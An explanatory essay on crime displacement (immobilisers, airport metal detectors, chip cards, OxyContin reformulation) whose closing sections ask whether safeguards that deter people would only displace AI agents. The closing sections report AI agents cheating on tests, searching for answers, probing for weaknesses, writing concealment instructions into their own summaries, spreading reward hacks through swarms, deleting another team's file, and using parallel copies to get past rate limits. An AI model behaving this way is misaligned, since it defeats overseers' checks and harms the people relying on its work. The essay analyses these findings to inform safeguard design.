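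Farrell thinks the Dutch estimate is too low. Some high-risk cars already had immobilisers before the study period began, and van Ours and Vollaard left out sports and luxury cars, which had high theft rates. They also measured displacement when unprotected cars were still plentiful. Twenty years after immobilisers first appeared, almost 90% of Dutch cars had one, so a thief would have had to search much harder for an easy target.

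These are good reasons to treat 40% as a minimum. Farrell suggests that immobilisers may even explain the entire fall in car theft. This is harder to establish because other security features and crime policies were changing too. In Australia, thefts of older cars fell along with thefts of new ones, and one study concluded that immobilisers explained only about half of the decline. Farrell replies that a national programme had fitted immobilisers to many older Australian cars. That may well be right, but it means that a car's age is a poor guide to whether it had one.

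### Forms of displacement and diffusion

Thieves who turned to older cars changed their target, one of the five usual forms of displacement. Suppose that a burglar normally enters houses from a back alley, and the residents install a gate that they lock at night. The burglar could change any of the following:

- **Place:** burgle houses in another neighbourhood.
- **Time:** come during the day, when the gate is open.
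- **Target:** break into a shop on the same street instead of a house.
- **Method:** enter the same houses from the front.
- **Offence:** steal bicycles instead.

CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a summary of a research review, adds a sixth form of displacement, in which new offenders take up the opportunity. After the port of Rotterdam tightened security, some port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking.

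Displacement can still leave society better off. If the burglar in the example steals one bicycle for every three burglaries the gate prevents, both the number of crimes and the harm from each have fallen. CREST therefore recommends comparing the harm a measure prevents with the harm it displaces, but found that few studies reported this.

The gate might also reduce burglary in streets without one, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives two explanations, deterrence and discouragement. In deterrence, offenders don't know exactly where a new measure applies, so they avoid a larger area than it covers. In discouragement, they overestimate how much effort crime now requires and decide that the rewards are too small. Both depend on what offenders believe, and a burglar who checked every street would soon find the ones without a gate.

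Evaluators examined 383 zones around the areas that took part in the New Deal for Communities, a British programme to improve deprived neighbourhoods. They saw signs that benefits had spread to 23% of the zones and that crime had moved into 2%, while the other 75% showed neither. The programme was a broad social one, so this is weak evidence about friction in particular. Tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s is a closer example. It reduced crime at the machines, with no evidence of a shift to bank robbery or other robberies.

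### What the reviews found

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick, so systematic reviews are a better guide to how often displacement happens. The best-known review of situational crime prevention is *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009). Of the more than 200 evaluations it considered, 102 included tests for displacement or diffusion. Many of these covered several forms or places, which gave 572 tests in total.

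| What might change | Tests | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All forms | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The overall figure of 26% is the share of tests that showed some sign of displacement, large or small, not the share of prevented crimes that happened somewhere else. Guerette and Bowers could compare sizes in only 13 studies. In those, when crime moved to another place, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

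The near tie between displacement and diffusion also depends heavily on the results for place, which accounts for almost half of the tests and is the only form where diffusion was more common than displacement. For the other four forms combined, displacement appeared in 28% of tests and diffusion in 17%. The evidence that benefits spread is therefore mostly about neighbouring streets. Much less of it concerns offenders changing their method, which researchers tested for only 49 times.

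According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, the figures come from two reviewers who read each evaluation and recorded whether it contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support a confident conclusion, and a few reported a result without giving any data, so the percentages are best read as a rough guide.

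Earlier reviews had broadly similar findings. In 1993, Eck examined 33 studies and found that only three reported substantial displacement. In 1994, Hesseling examined 55 studies and found that 33 reported at least some displacement and 22 reported none. The two results are compatible, since displacement can be common without being large.

*Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 44 studies of policing focused on particular areas, 16 of which had enough data for a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of results). Crime and disorder fell significantly in the targeted areas. Any increases nearby were not statistically significant, and diffusion of benefits was more likely than displacement. The review avoids some problems of simply counting studies because it accounts for the size of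 each effect. But it mainly concerns the risk of meeting a police officer rather than the effort a crime takes.

CREST's review, which covers studies published up to March 2021, found that 38 of the 69 studies that tested for displacement detected some (55%). This is a much higher share than Guerette and Bowers reported, but they counted tests, while CREST counted studies. If a study checks six places and finds an increase in one, CREST counts the whole study as positive, whereas Guerette and Bowers's method counts one positive result and five negative ones.

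This difference could easily account for the gap. Guerette and Bowers averaged between five and six tests per study. If each test had an independent 26% chance of showing displacement, about four out of five studies would show it at least once. Tests within a study are not independent, so the real share should be lower. The 55% figure is therefore not evidence that displacement has become more common.

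CREST also reports that 30 of the 33 studies that tested for diffusion found it, and concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is shaky because fewer than half as many studies tested for diffusion as for displacement, and researchers are probably more likely to test for it when their figures already show a fall in crime nearby. Like the earlier reviewers, CREST found far more evidence about changes of location than about other kinds of displacement. Of the 38 studies with signs of displacement, 28 involved a change of location, and half of those concerned surveillance, mostly police patrols. Only two studies linked burglary precautions such as stronger doors to a change of method.

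### How much crime moved

Knowing that some crime moved is less useful than knowing how much. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced a simple measure in 2003, the weighted displacement quotient, in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, sets out the formula. It uses crime counts from a treated area (A), a buffer area to which crime might move (B) and a control area that shows the general trend (C). With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it, the quotient is:

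(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The first bracket is the change in the ratio of buffer-area offences to control-area offences, and the second is the same change for the treated area. Suppose that offences fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area, rise from 50 to 58 in the buffer area, and stay at 1,000 in the control area. The first bracket is then 0.058 − 0.050 = 0.008, and the second is 0.060 − 0.100 = −0.040. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.2.

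A negative quotient indicates displacement, and −0.2 means that a fifth of the gain was displaced. The treated area had 40 fewer offences and the buffer area had eight more, a net reduction of 32. At −1, the increase in the buffer area would cancel the whole gain, and below −1 there would be a net increase in offences. A positive quotient indicates diffusion, and it would have been +0.2 if offences in the buffer area had fallen from 50 to 42.

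The control area matters because crime may be changing everywhere. If offences in the control area had fallen from 1,000 to 900, one would expect 90 offences in the treated area and 45 in the buffer area without any intervention. The measure would then have prevented 30 offences rather than 40, and the buffer area would have had 13 more than expected. The quotient would be −0.43, which is more than twice as much displacement as before, although the counts in the treated and buffer areas are the same.

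Choosing a control area too close to the treated area causes a different error. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48*, crime falls from 100 to 75 in a treated area and rises from 100 to 110 next door. An evaluator using the neighbouring area as the control would assume that crime in the treated area would also have risen to 110, and would conclude that the measure prevented 35 crimes. If the 10 additional crimes had moved there from the treated area, the net reduction would be only 15.

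Cahill applied the quotient to the redevelopment of five public housing sites, measuring crime in two rings around them, extending to 1,000 and 2,000 feet. The results for Washington, D.C. consistently indicated diffusion. Those for Milwaukee were mixed, with displacement for some combinations of area and period. The quotient is quick to calculate, but Cahill stresses that it is only descriptive.

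The quotient does not show whether a change might be due to chance. In an area with about 50 offences a year, the number often changes by eight or ten from one year to the next for no particular reason, so the increase from 50 to 58 in the worked example could easily be ordinary variation rather than displacement. The quotient also becomes unreliable when crime in the treated area has hardly changed, because the second bracket is then close to zero. If the measure did not reduce crime there at all, there was no gain for displacement to offset.

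### What the studies can miss

Weisburd and Green showed how hard displacement is to detect, even in a carefully designed experiment. Researchers in Minneapolis had randomly assigned extra police patrols to half of 110 small crime hot spots. Weisburd and Green looked for displacement within two blocks of the places where emergency calls about crime had fallen significantly.

At one hot spot, calls had fallen by 49 in a year, while the surrounding blocks had 1,116. Even if all 49 had moved into those blocks, their total would have risen by only about 4%, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Searching a wider area would have made the rise even harder to detect. The areas around different hot spots also overlapped, because the original researchers had spaced the hot spots to keep the patrols separate, not to track displaced crime. Weisburd and Green were concerned that such studies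 are biased towards finding no displacement. They added that equal amounts of displacement and diffusion would cancel out and look like no change.

Researchers have good reason to look for displaced crime nearby first, since offenders tend to prefer places, targets and methods they already know. But crime can also move outside the study area or into offences that rarely appear in police data. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites internet fraud, which is hard to detect, and shoplifting, which victims seldom report. It accepts that research may therefore undercount displacement, but still considers displacement a much smaller problem than people once believed.

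A short evaluation can miss a slow change in offenders' methods and exaggerate a temporary change of target. If van Ours and Vollaard had been able to study only the first two or three years of the immobiliser, they could not have known whether thieves would eventually learn to get around it. They would also have measured displacement to older cars near its peak, before most of those cars had left the road.

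The gas figures are less vulnerable to these problems than most of the evidence. They cover a whole country over twelve years, and a death is likely to enter the national statistics whatever the method. The car theft figures fall in between. Owners report most thefts to the police, so the data show a shift from new cars to old ones, but they would not show a car thief switching to online fraud.

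## Determined offenders and the routes they switch to

Average displacement rates combine people who steal a car to get home with people who steal cars for a living. Predicting what a particular safeguard will do requires a theory of who switches and what they switch to.

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, developed such a theory from their rational choice approach. They argued that each kind of crime has "choice-structuring properties", meaning its particular opportunities, drawbacks and benefits. In their view, offenders who can no longer commit one crime will switch only to another that requires similar skills and nerve and offers similar rewards. Pickpockets and muggers both take wallets, for example, but pickpockets avoid the confrontation that muggers rely on. On this theory, few pickpockets would turn to mugging if pockets became harder to pick.

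The theory can easily become circular, because one can decide afterwards whether two crimes were similar by looking at whether offenders switched between them. It makes a prediction only if someone lists the relevant properties in advance.

### Motivation, familiarity and opportunity

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives three predictors of displacement that an analyst can assess before introducing a safeguard.

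Whether offenders switch to another crime when one is blocked depends partly on their motivation. Career criminals and people who steal to pay for an addiction are more likely to look for another crime, while opportunists are more likely to stop. People who offend for money tend to look for something that pays about as well. Crimes driven by emotion, including much violence and vandalism, depend more on the situation, and the people who commit them are less likely to switch once it changes.

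Familiarity is the second predictor. The places offenders know best are mostly those where they live, work, shop and visit relatives, along with the routes between them. The third is opportunity, meaning whether other suitable targets are nearby. Displacement to the surrounding streets is particularly likely around a shopping centre or drug market that offenders travel to because they expect to find opportunities there.

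Offenders are less likely to switch to an alternative that is less familiar to them, a pattern criminologists call "familiarity decay." Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, credits the idea to John Eck and reasons that a second switch should be less likely than the first, because each switch takes offenders further from what they know. If half of a group switched after one safeguard and a quarter of those switched again after the next, only one in eight would still be offending. Barnes suggests that a series of blocked routes could lead some people to give up crime.

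Some switches require much more learning than others. A burglar who can no longer work at night can use the same skills during the day, but someone who moves from forging cheques to credit card fraud has to learn new techniques and is more likely to fail or get caught at first. Thomas Gabor suggested that offenders therefore try a new location first, then a new target or method, and a different crime only as a last resort. This order is plausible, but the review evidence gives it little support. Signs of a change of offence were about as common as signs of a change of place, although researchers tested for the two in different sets of studies.

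Barnes also warns that a safeguard that blocks only one small part of a crime can make matters worse in the long run. Offenders need to make only a minor adjustment, which they can learn at their own pace, and they end up with a wider range of methods. Forcing a large change would be better, but Barnes leaves open whether to introduce several measures at once or add them one by one as offenders adapt.

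Familiarity can also spread from one offender to another, so a method that almost nobody knows may not stay unfamiliar for long once someone has shown that it works. In November 1971, a man using the name D.B. Cooper hijacked an American airliner, collected $200,000 and escaped by parachute, and a series of hijackings for ransom followed. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) describes a study by Holden of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972. Holden estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom led to two further attempts on average, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed hijackings had no such effect.

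### Metal detectors and hijackings

American airports introduced metal detectors and compulsory passenger screening in early 1973, and 11 hijackings took place from then until the end of 1976. In *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, William Landes estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without screening and with the risk of capture still at its 1972 level. Fear of punishment may explain some of the fall. Landes reports that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that sentences between 1972 and 1974 averaged almost 30 years.

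Landes studied only hijackings, so he could not tell whether the people who stopped hijacking planes did something else instead. Enders and Sandler (1993) studied this question for transnational terrorism in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly data on different types of attack from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, and tested whether the numbers changed after a new policy. This let them see whether a fall in one type of attack coincided with a rise in another.

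Research found that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, while kidnappings and assassinations increased. So did "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. But incidents involving diplomats fell.

Most of this fits Cornish and Clarke's theory. Kidnappings and barricade missions give a group publicity and hostages to bargain with, just as hijackings do. Assassinations provide no hostages, so they are a poorer match, unless the attackers mainly wanted attention.

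It is harder to say how much of the benefit this shift cancelled. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an article about Enders's research, reports that other attacks replaced hijackings one for one. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime prevention measures, reports a similar result from a review that pooled five studies. Tighter airport security was associated with about 6.3 fewer hijackings and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The combined effect was not statistically significant.

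These results are consistent with complete displacement but don't establish it, because the total could have risen or fallen moderately without the change being statistically significant. Four of the five studies also used data from largely the same period, 1968 to 1988, so they are not five independent tests.

Some hijackers were not terrorists, and they had different alternatives. Dugan and colleagues analysed more than 800 attempted hijackings around the world before 1986 to estimate how each policy changed the rate at which new attempts followed earlier ones. They estimated that metal detectors and the accompanying security measures reduced this rate by about 61% overall and about 80% for flights from American airports.

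The reduction was about 63% for hijackings without a terrorist motive and about 47% for terrorist hijackings. Because the second figure was not statistically significant, Dugan and colleagues concluded that the policies had affected only the non-terrorists, which overstates the evidence. The estimate for terrorists is based on only 123 cases, and its margin of error runs from a reduction of about 76% to an increase of about 17%. The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance, as they acknowledge. The figures are therefore compatible with Enders and Sandler's finding that terrorists hijacked fewer planes.

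In about a third of the attempts, the hijackers tried to divert the plane to Cuba. Many of them only wanted to get there, so taking hostages in an embassy would not have helped them. After Cuba made hijacking a crime, attempts of this kind fell by about a third, before any further reduction from metal detectors. The law made Cuba a much less attractive destination without making planes harder to seize. Dugan and colleagues had data only on hijackings, so they could not check whether would-be hijackers found another way to travel.

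Metal detectors added friction but were not a hard barrier, because some hijackers still succeeded. For a typical American flight, the estimated chance that an attempt would succeed fell from 30% to 5%. A hijacker who could keep trying would therefore need an average of 20 attempts, up from about three. But this kind of friction is far more effective when failure removes the attacker, and few hijackers get a second attempt because a failed one usually ends in arrest or death.

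### Chip cards and the next best route

The chip on a payment card is much closer to a hard barrier than the magnetic stripe. The stripe carries the same data every time, so a copy works as well as the original. The chip uses a secret key to produce a new code for each purchase, so someone who records one code cannot use it for the next purchase, however many times they try.

Counterfeiting fell in countries that adopted chip cards, but fraud without the card present, mainly in online and telephone purchases, grew. For such purchases, a criminal could often use the card's number and other printed details without the chip. Not all of the growth was displacement, since some would have happened anyway as people shopped online more. But switching was easy for criminals who already dealt in stolen card details, because they could use them to obtain the same kinds of goods from the same accounts.

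A hard barrier can displace as much crime as friction does. Suppose a criminal makes $100 an hour from counterfeit cards and could make $95 an hour from online fraud. A safeguard that adds $10 an hour to the cost of counterfeiting reduces the income from it to $90, so the criminal switches to online fraud and makes $5 an hour less than before. A safeguard that makes counterfeiting impossible has the same result.

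If the next best crime paid only $20 an hour, a criminal facing friction would accept the extra $10 cost and keep counterfeiting. The hard barrier would cut the criminal's income by $80 an hour, and many people would presumably quit crime at that point.

A hard barrier therefore protects its own route better than friction does, but it doesn't make the other routes less profitable. Once a safeguard is strong enough to make the next best route more attractive, strengthening it further causes no more switching and prevents no more crime by the people who switch. To reduce fraud by these people, the banks and shops would have to protect online purchases as well.

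### Opioids and attacks for hire

In 2010 the manufacturer of OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller, replaced the tablets with a version harder to crush or dissolve. The change aimed friction at people who misused the drug while keeping the tablets available to patients. Alpert, Powell and Pacula found that heroin deaths afterward rose more in American states where misuse had been common before the change than in states where it had been rarer.

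The comparison is informative because a nationwide increase in heroin supply should have affected both groups of states. It can't rule out every other explanation, since heroin dealers may have had separate reasons to expand where opioid misuse was highest. But all three predictors made displacement likely. Addiction is a strong motive, heroin has similar effects, and it was available in many places.

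Attack-for-hire websites show that a market can recover quickly from a police crackdown even if many of its customers are not especially determined. For a small fee, these sites flood a victim's internet connection with traffic and knock it offline. Police in several countries have shut down groups of them at once. The number of attacks typically fell afterwards, then recovered within weeks or months as customers moved to the remaining sites and some operators reopened under new names.

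A customer who wants to disrupt an opponent's game doesn't need a career criminal's motivation to try a second website. A mild grudge may be enough, because the service, the price and the skill required are almost the same.

Even if the operators don't return, newcomers may take their place, and Barnes expects them to learn quickly because their predecessors have already shown what works. Closing a website can therefore stop its owner for good and still have little lasting effect on the number of attacks.

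### Benign and malign displacement

As Barnes explains, the criminologists Barr and Pease called displacement "benign" when it leaves society better off, as when a burglar turns to stealing bicycles, and "malign" when it makes things worse. They also counted displacement as benign when it moves crime out of a neighbourhood that has had far more than its share. This is more controversial, because the total amount of crime may be the same and people in the neighbourhood that receives it have reason to object.

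Suppose offenders replace a share *d* of the prevented crimes, and each replacement does *h* times as much harm as the original. For every unit of harm prevented, the replacements cause *dh* units, so the net benefit is 1 − *dh*. If offenders replace half the prevented crimes with ones that are half as harmful, three-quarters of the benefit remains. If the replacements are twice as harmful as the originals, no benefit remains, even though fewer crimes occur, and if they are more harmful than that, the safeguard increases total harm.

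Enders and Sandler found that when governments fortified their embassies, barricade missions decreased in the long run but assassinations increased. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that attackers may have carried out fewer recorded incidents but harmed people more, because they had switched their targets from buildings to people.

It is less clear whether metal detectors reduced harm overall. A hijacking can put more than a hundred people at risk, while a kidnapping usually involves only a few, so replacing each hijacking with one kidnapping might well reduce harm. Replacing hijackings with assassinations could increase it, since hijackers often released their passengers unharmed and assassins intend to kill. Attack counts can't settle this without data on deaths and injuries.

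Displacement can also look benign to one group and malign to another. Barnes remarks that millions of airline passengers would be satisfied with airport security even if it had moved every attack elsewhere. *The Challenge of Terrorism* (Sandler, Arce and Enders, 2008) points out that tighter security in rich countries can lead terrorists to attack those countries' people and property abroad, where protection is weaker. A government that counts only attacks within its own borders will then overstate the benefit of its spending.

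People who switched from OxyContin to heroin were probably worse off, because a prescription tablet contains a known dose, while the strength of street heroin varies and buyers often can't tell what is in it. Judging the policy as a whole would also mean counting the people who never began misusing the new tablets, an effect that may take many years to show up in the figures.

### Offenders who gave up or lost time

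Some people with a financial motive stop when their usual crime becomes harder. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites the case of Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud and there was no evidence that offenders had moved to any of a range of other crimes. This contrasts with chip cards, which also made a means of payment harder to misuse. Swedish cheque fraudsters probably had no other crime that was as easy and paid as well, although the lack of evidence for a switch doesn't prove this.

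Street closures and intensive policing disrupted a street prostitution market in London, and there was little evidence that the women moved to other areas. Researchers learned that many had taken up the work only because it was an easy way to earn money, and gave it up when it became riskier and more difficult. The case suggests that repeatedly doing something for money is not reliable evidence of strong motivation. The outcome may also have depended on whether the women had other ways to earn a living, since people can turn to legal work when an opportunity is blocked.

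A third case shows how easily people assume that displacement has happened. After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, critics claimed that the dealers had moved to another drug market. But that market was much smaller and sold heroin, and observers saw none of the former marijuana dealers there. Competition may also prevent such a move, because established dealers defend their territory against newcomers.

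Even highly motivated offenders commit fewer crimes while they find new places or learn new methods. An offender who commits one crime a week and needs ten weeks to learn a new method commits ten fewer crimes, even if he then returns to his old rate. The Dutch car thieves lost much more time, taking about ten years to find a technical way around the immobiliser. The size of the benefit depends on how long learning takes, which could be very different for an AI agent.

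None of these cases rules out displacement to somewhere nobody looked. Barr and Pease argued that no study could ever rule out total displacement. Barnes adds that published evaluations are a biased sample, because successful programmes are more likely to be evaluated and to have the results published.

The objection is correct but limited. If displaced crime could have gone anywhere, no evidence could count against its existence. Researchers can at least use Cornish and Clarke's theory to decide where to look first. When they check the most similar crimes and find no increase, as in Sweden, complete displacement becomes less likely, because the offenders would have had to switch to less suitable crimes.

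Researchers also disagree about what counts as a switch. In a study of burglars, Bennett and Wright counted an offender as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day. That is probably too strict, since an offender might wait a week for a better opportunity. The loosest definition would count any later crime as displacement, so every offender who did not give up crime completely would be displaced. Studies using different definitions could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a measure stopped the same burglar or only displaced him.

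Displacement is even harder to identify over longer periods. Clarke and Mayhew observed that better security had almost eliminated bank burglaries, and that later generations of offenders no longer considered them. They did not regard the crimes those offenders committed instead as displacement. Barnes replies that a young man who robs convenience stores because he doesn't know how to break into a vault has, in a sense, been displaced by security installed before he began. If so, the displacement is partly malign, because robbing a shop threatens someone directly, unlike burgling an empty bank. But he may well have robbed shops anyway, and crime figures cannot show what he would have done if vaults had stayed easy to open.

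## Whether the human evidence applies to tireless agents

In most of the human studies, added effort prevented more crime than it moved. A pessimist about AI agents could accept all of that evidence and still argue as follows:

1. Displacement among people is limited because people have limited motivation, time, knowledge and nearby opportunities.
2. AI agents lack most of these limits.
3. So friction that deters people will displace agents.

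The first premise is plausible. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses much the same list of limits to explain why displacement often doesn't occur. The premise also fits the Dutch car thieves, among whom joyriders gave up more readily than professionals. But crime counts before and after a measure can't show which limit stopped a particular offender, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes.

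Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. An agent without human limits can switch to another route, but it may have other limits, and its training may lead it to stop when it encounters a rule.

### Motivation and the sources of persistence

A career criminal who meets a better lock carries on because he wants the money. An agent's persistence, meaning its continued pursuit of a goal after failure, comes from the loop it runs in. The harness feeds the result of each action, including a failure such as a refused download, back to the model and prompts it for the next one, until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a preset limit.

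Training also makes agents more persistent, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and finishing a task usually earns more than abandoning it. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a training run behind the model responsible for the largest incident of 2026 reinforced probing for weaknesses, among other behaviours, and that such probing became more common. Persistence can also belong to a group, since other copies of an agent may still be working on the same goal after one fails.

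Persistence is not inevitable in AI agents. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 security puzzles under three sets of instructions. When the instructions asked for a legitimate solution, one model, Grok 4.20, ended 18 of its 23 attempts within six messages, and in 13 it never used a tool. The researchers excluded these attempts as invalid, and the early endings may reflect a malfunction. But the same model worked on the puzzles under the other two sets of instructions, so a few sentences were apparently enough to make a persistent agent give up early.

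The same model can behave like a career criminal or an opportunist, depending on its instructions and harness, whereas in the human case these are different people. The second premise is therefore only partly right about motivation. An agent won't necessarily lose interest as a person does, but the people who configure it can strongly influence when it stops.

### Time and fatigue

The best-known measure of how much work AI models can do is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates them. It is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They estimate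 that it doubles every 3.6 months, which would be roughly a tenfold increase in a year if the trend continued.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works before giving up. A model might finish a 27-hour task in one hour. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe runs of 10 to 34 hours, which are more direct evidence of persistence. The horizon still matters for friction because tedious safeguards often consist of many easy steps, and people lose patience with them long before the steps become too hard.

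A model with a 50% success rate won't necessarily fix half of its failures on a second attempt. It might succeed every time at half of the tasks and never at the rest, in which case retrying would gain nothing. Some tasks are beyond the model's ability, and for those friction and a hard barrier have the same effect.

The exact horizon is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

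A stronger objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data indicated and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are a good reason not to assume that an agent can carry out a month-long plan in a messy company network, but they give less reason to doubt that it can get past a waiting period and a puzzle, which demand far less than research does.

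The type of task matters too. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations designed by models useful. But getting past a safeguard is usually easy to verify. An agent can check whether a file arrived, for example, so it can learn from each attempt without much judgment.

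Running many copies of an agent can shorten the delay further. Suppose a website makes each visitor wait 15 minutes between attempts, and success takes 200 attempts. A person working eight-hour days would need more than six days. One agent would need about two, because it works through the night. If the website treats 100 copies as separate visitors, each needs two attempts, and they finish in about 15 minutes. If it applies one limit to all of them, the copies save no time.

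Agents do have a weakness on long runs that somewhat resembles fatigue. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness periodically replaces older material with a summary. The summary loses details, so the agent may retry an approach that already failed. It may also lose track of a restriction it received at the start, so this weakness doesn't always help the defender.

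Summaries can also preserve unwanted behaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe models that wrote instructions to conceal mistakes into their own summaries, and these instructions were often followed in later stages of the work. Long runs are also harder to supervise. Kouremetis and colleagues used a model to look for cheating in their transcripts, and the model missed more cheating once a transcript exceeded 100 messages.

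The second premise is largely correct about time. An agent does not get bored or need sleep, but it is still limited by its computing budget, lost context and the difficulty of the task.

### Knowledge of other routes

Offenders may not know which alternatives exist. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a shop known for selling alcohol to minors. If it stops, minors probably won't try the next shop, because most shops refuse them and they may not know which others would sell to them. An agent in a similar position could contact every shop in town within minutes.

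A language model has also been trained on descriptions of far more methods than any one offender has practised. A burglar who turns to card fraud must learn new skills, but a model's training data probably describes both crimes. Familiarity decay, the tendency to avoid less familiar alternatives, should therefore be much weaker in models for publicly documented methods.

The effect of friction may not disappear with tireless agents. A model has little advance information about a company's private software or where an organisation keeps its files, and having read about a method doesn't ensure that it can make the method work. Agents also strongly favour some routes over others. When Kouremetis and colleagues gave no instruction about cheating, their models tried to cheat on 167 tasks. They searched online for published answers in 161 of these and looked for the answer in the test environment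 in only 15, with some tasks involving both. The models may have favoured searching because it was familiar or because it was easier, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Knowledge can spread quickly between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had passed. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

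Car thieves took ten years to get around the immobiliser, but agents with a shared workspace probably won't need that long to get around a safeguard, because one agent's success may be enough to teach the rest. Agents that share no files or messages would each have to find a way around it themselves. The second premise is therefore strongest for public methods and connected agents, and much less certain for private systems and isolated agents.

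### Distance between routes

A burglar needs more effort to reach the next town than the next street. For an agent, a server on another continent is about as easy to reach as one in the next room, provided the network allows the connection. Software also contains many substitutes. A public file may have copies on several sites, and a program may offer two ways to request the same record. An agent can switch from one to another in seconds.

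This makes adjacent routes unusually convenient where they exist, but a developer who builds a sandbox can exclude them by choosing which files and connections it contains. If the sandbox has no network connection, the agent can't use copies of a file stored elsewhere, however many there are. Police don't have this control, because they can't remove the other houses on a street.

Some evidence suggests that reducing opportunities works on agents. Kouremetis and colleagues cite the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, in which Thaman tested 13 models in sandboxes without internet access. Tightening the test environment reduced the models' use of loopholes by about 88%. The test covered a limited set of tasks, but the result doesn't depend on whether agents get tired or fear punishment.

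The availability of nearby opportunities is thus the only human limit that can either not apply to an agent at all or apply much more strictly, depending on the agent's environment. So the second premise is true of an agent on the open internet but may be false of one in a well-built sandbox.

### Who bears the cost

Lemieux and Abouzeid found signs of rational choice in the 2026 incidents, including comparisons between options and moves to easier routes, but the agents bore none of the costs. This weakens friction that works by making attempts expensive. In the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, the average attempt used about 3.7 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, one attempt would cost about $7 and 100 attempts about $700. A person might give up a free afternoon to avoid wasting $700, but an agent has no money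 of its own to save, and its owner may not see the bill until the next morning.

A budget can restore the missing limit. If the harness stops the agent after $50 of computing, the agent's lack of concern about money no longer matters. But the budget doesn't make the agent prefer permitted routes, and it could even favour a shortcut that uses fewer steps than honest work. Kouremetis and colleagues capped every attempt at 30 minutes or 1,000 steps, and under the plain instructions the models still tried to cheat on a third of the tasks.

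A criminal who directs an agent pays for its computing and wants a profit, so a safeguard that makes each success cost more than it earns may stop him. Higher costs are much less likely to influence an agent that strays from a legitimate task, unless the person paying for it notices and intervenes.

### Willingness to break rules

A tireless agent that won't use a forbidden route poses little danger, however many routes it can find. Models differ greatly in this respect. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

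OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The rates for three Google models were 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If these rates carried over to agents that met a block with a forbidden way around it, about eight of every 1,000 copies of Astra would use the forbidden route, compared with 628 of every 1,000 copies of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same safeguard could therefore appear far more effective with one model than with another.

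A low cheating rate is less reassuring when many copies of a model run. If each of 100 copies independently had a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat would be about 55%. This is only a rough guide because the 0.8% rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others would have the same average, so the risk on a particular task could be much higher or zero.

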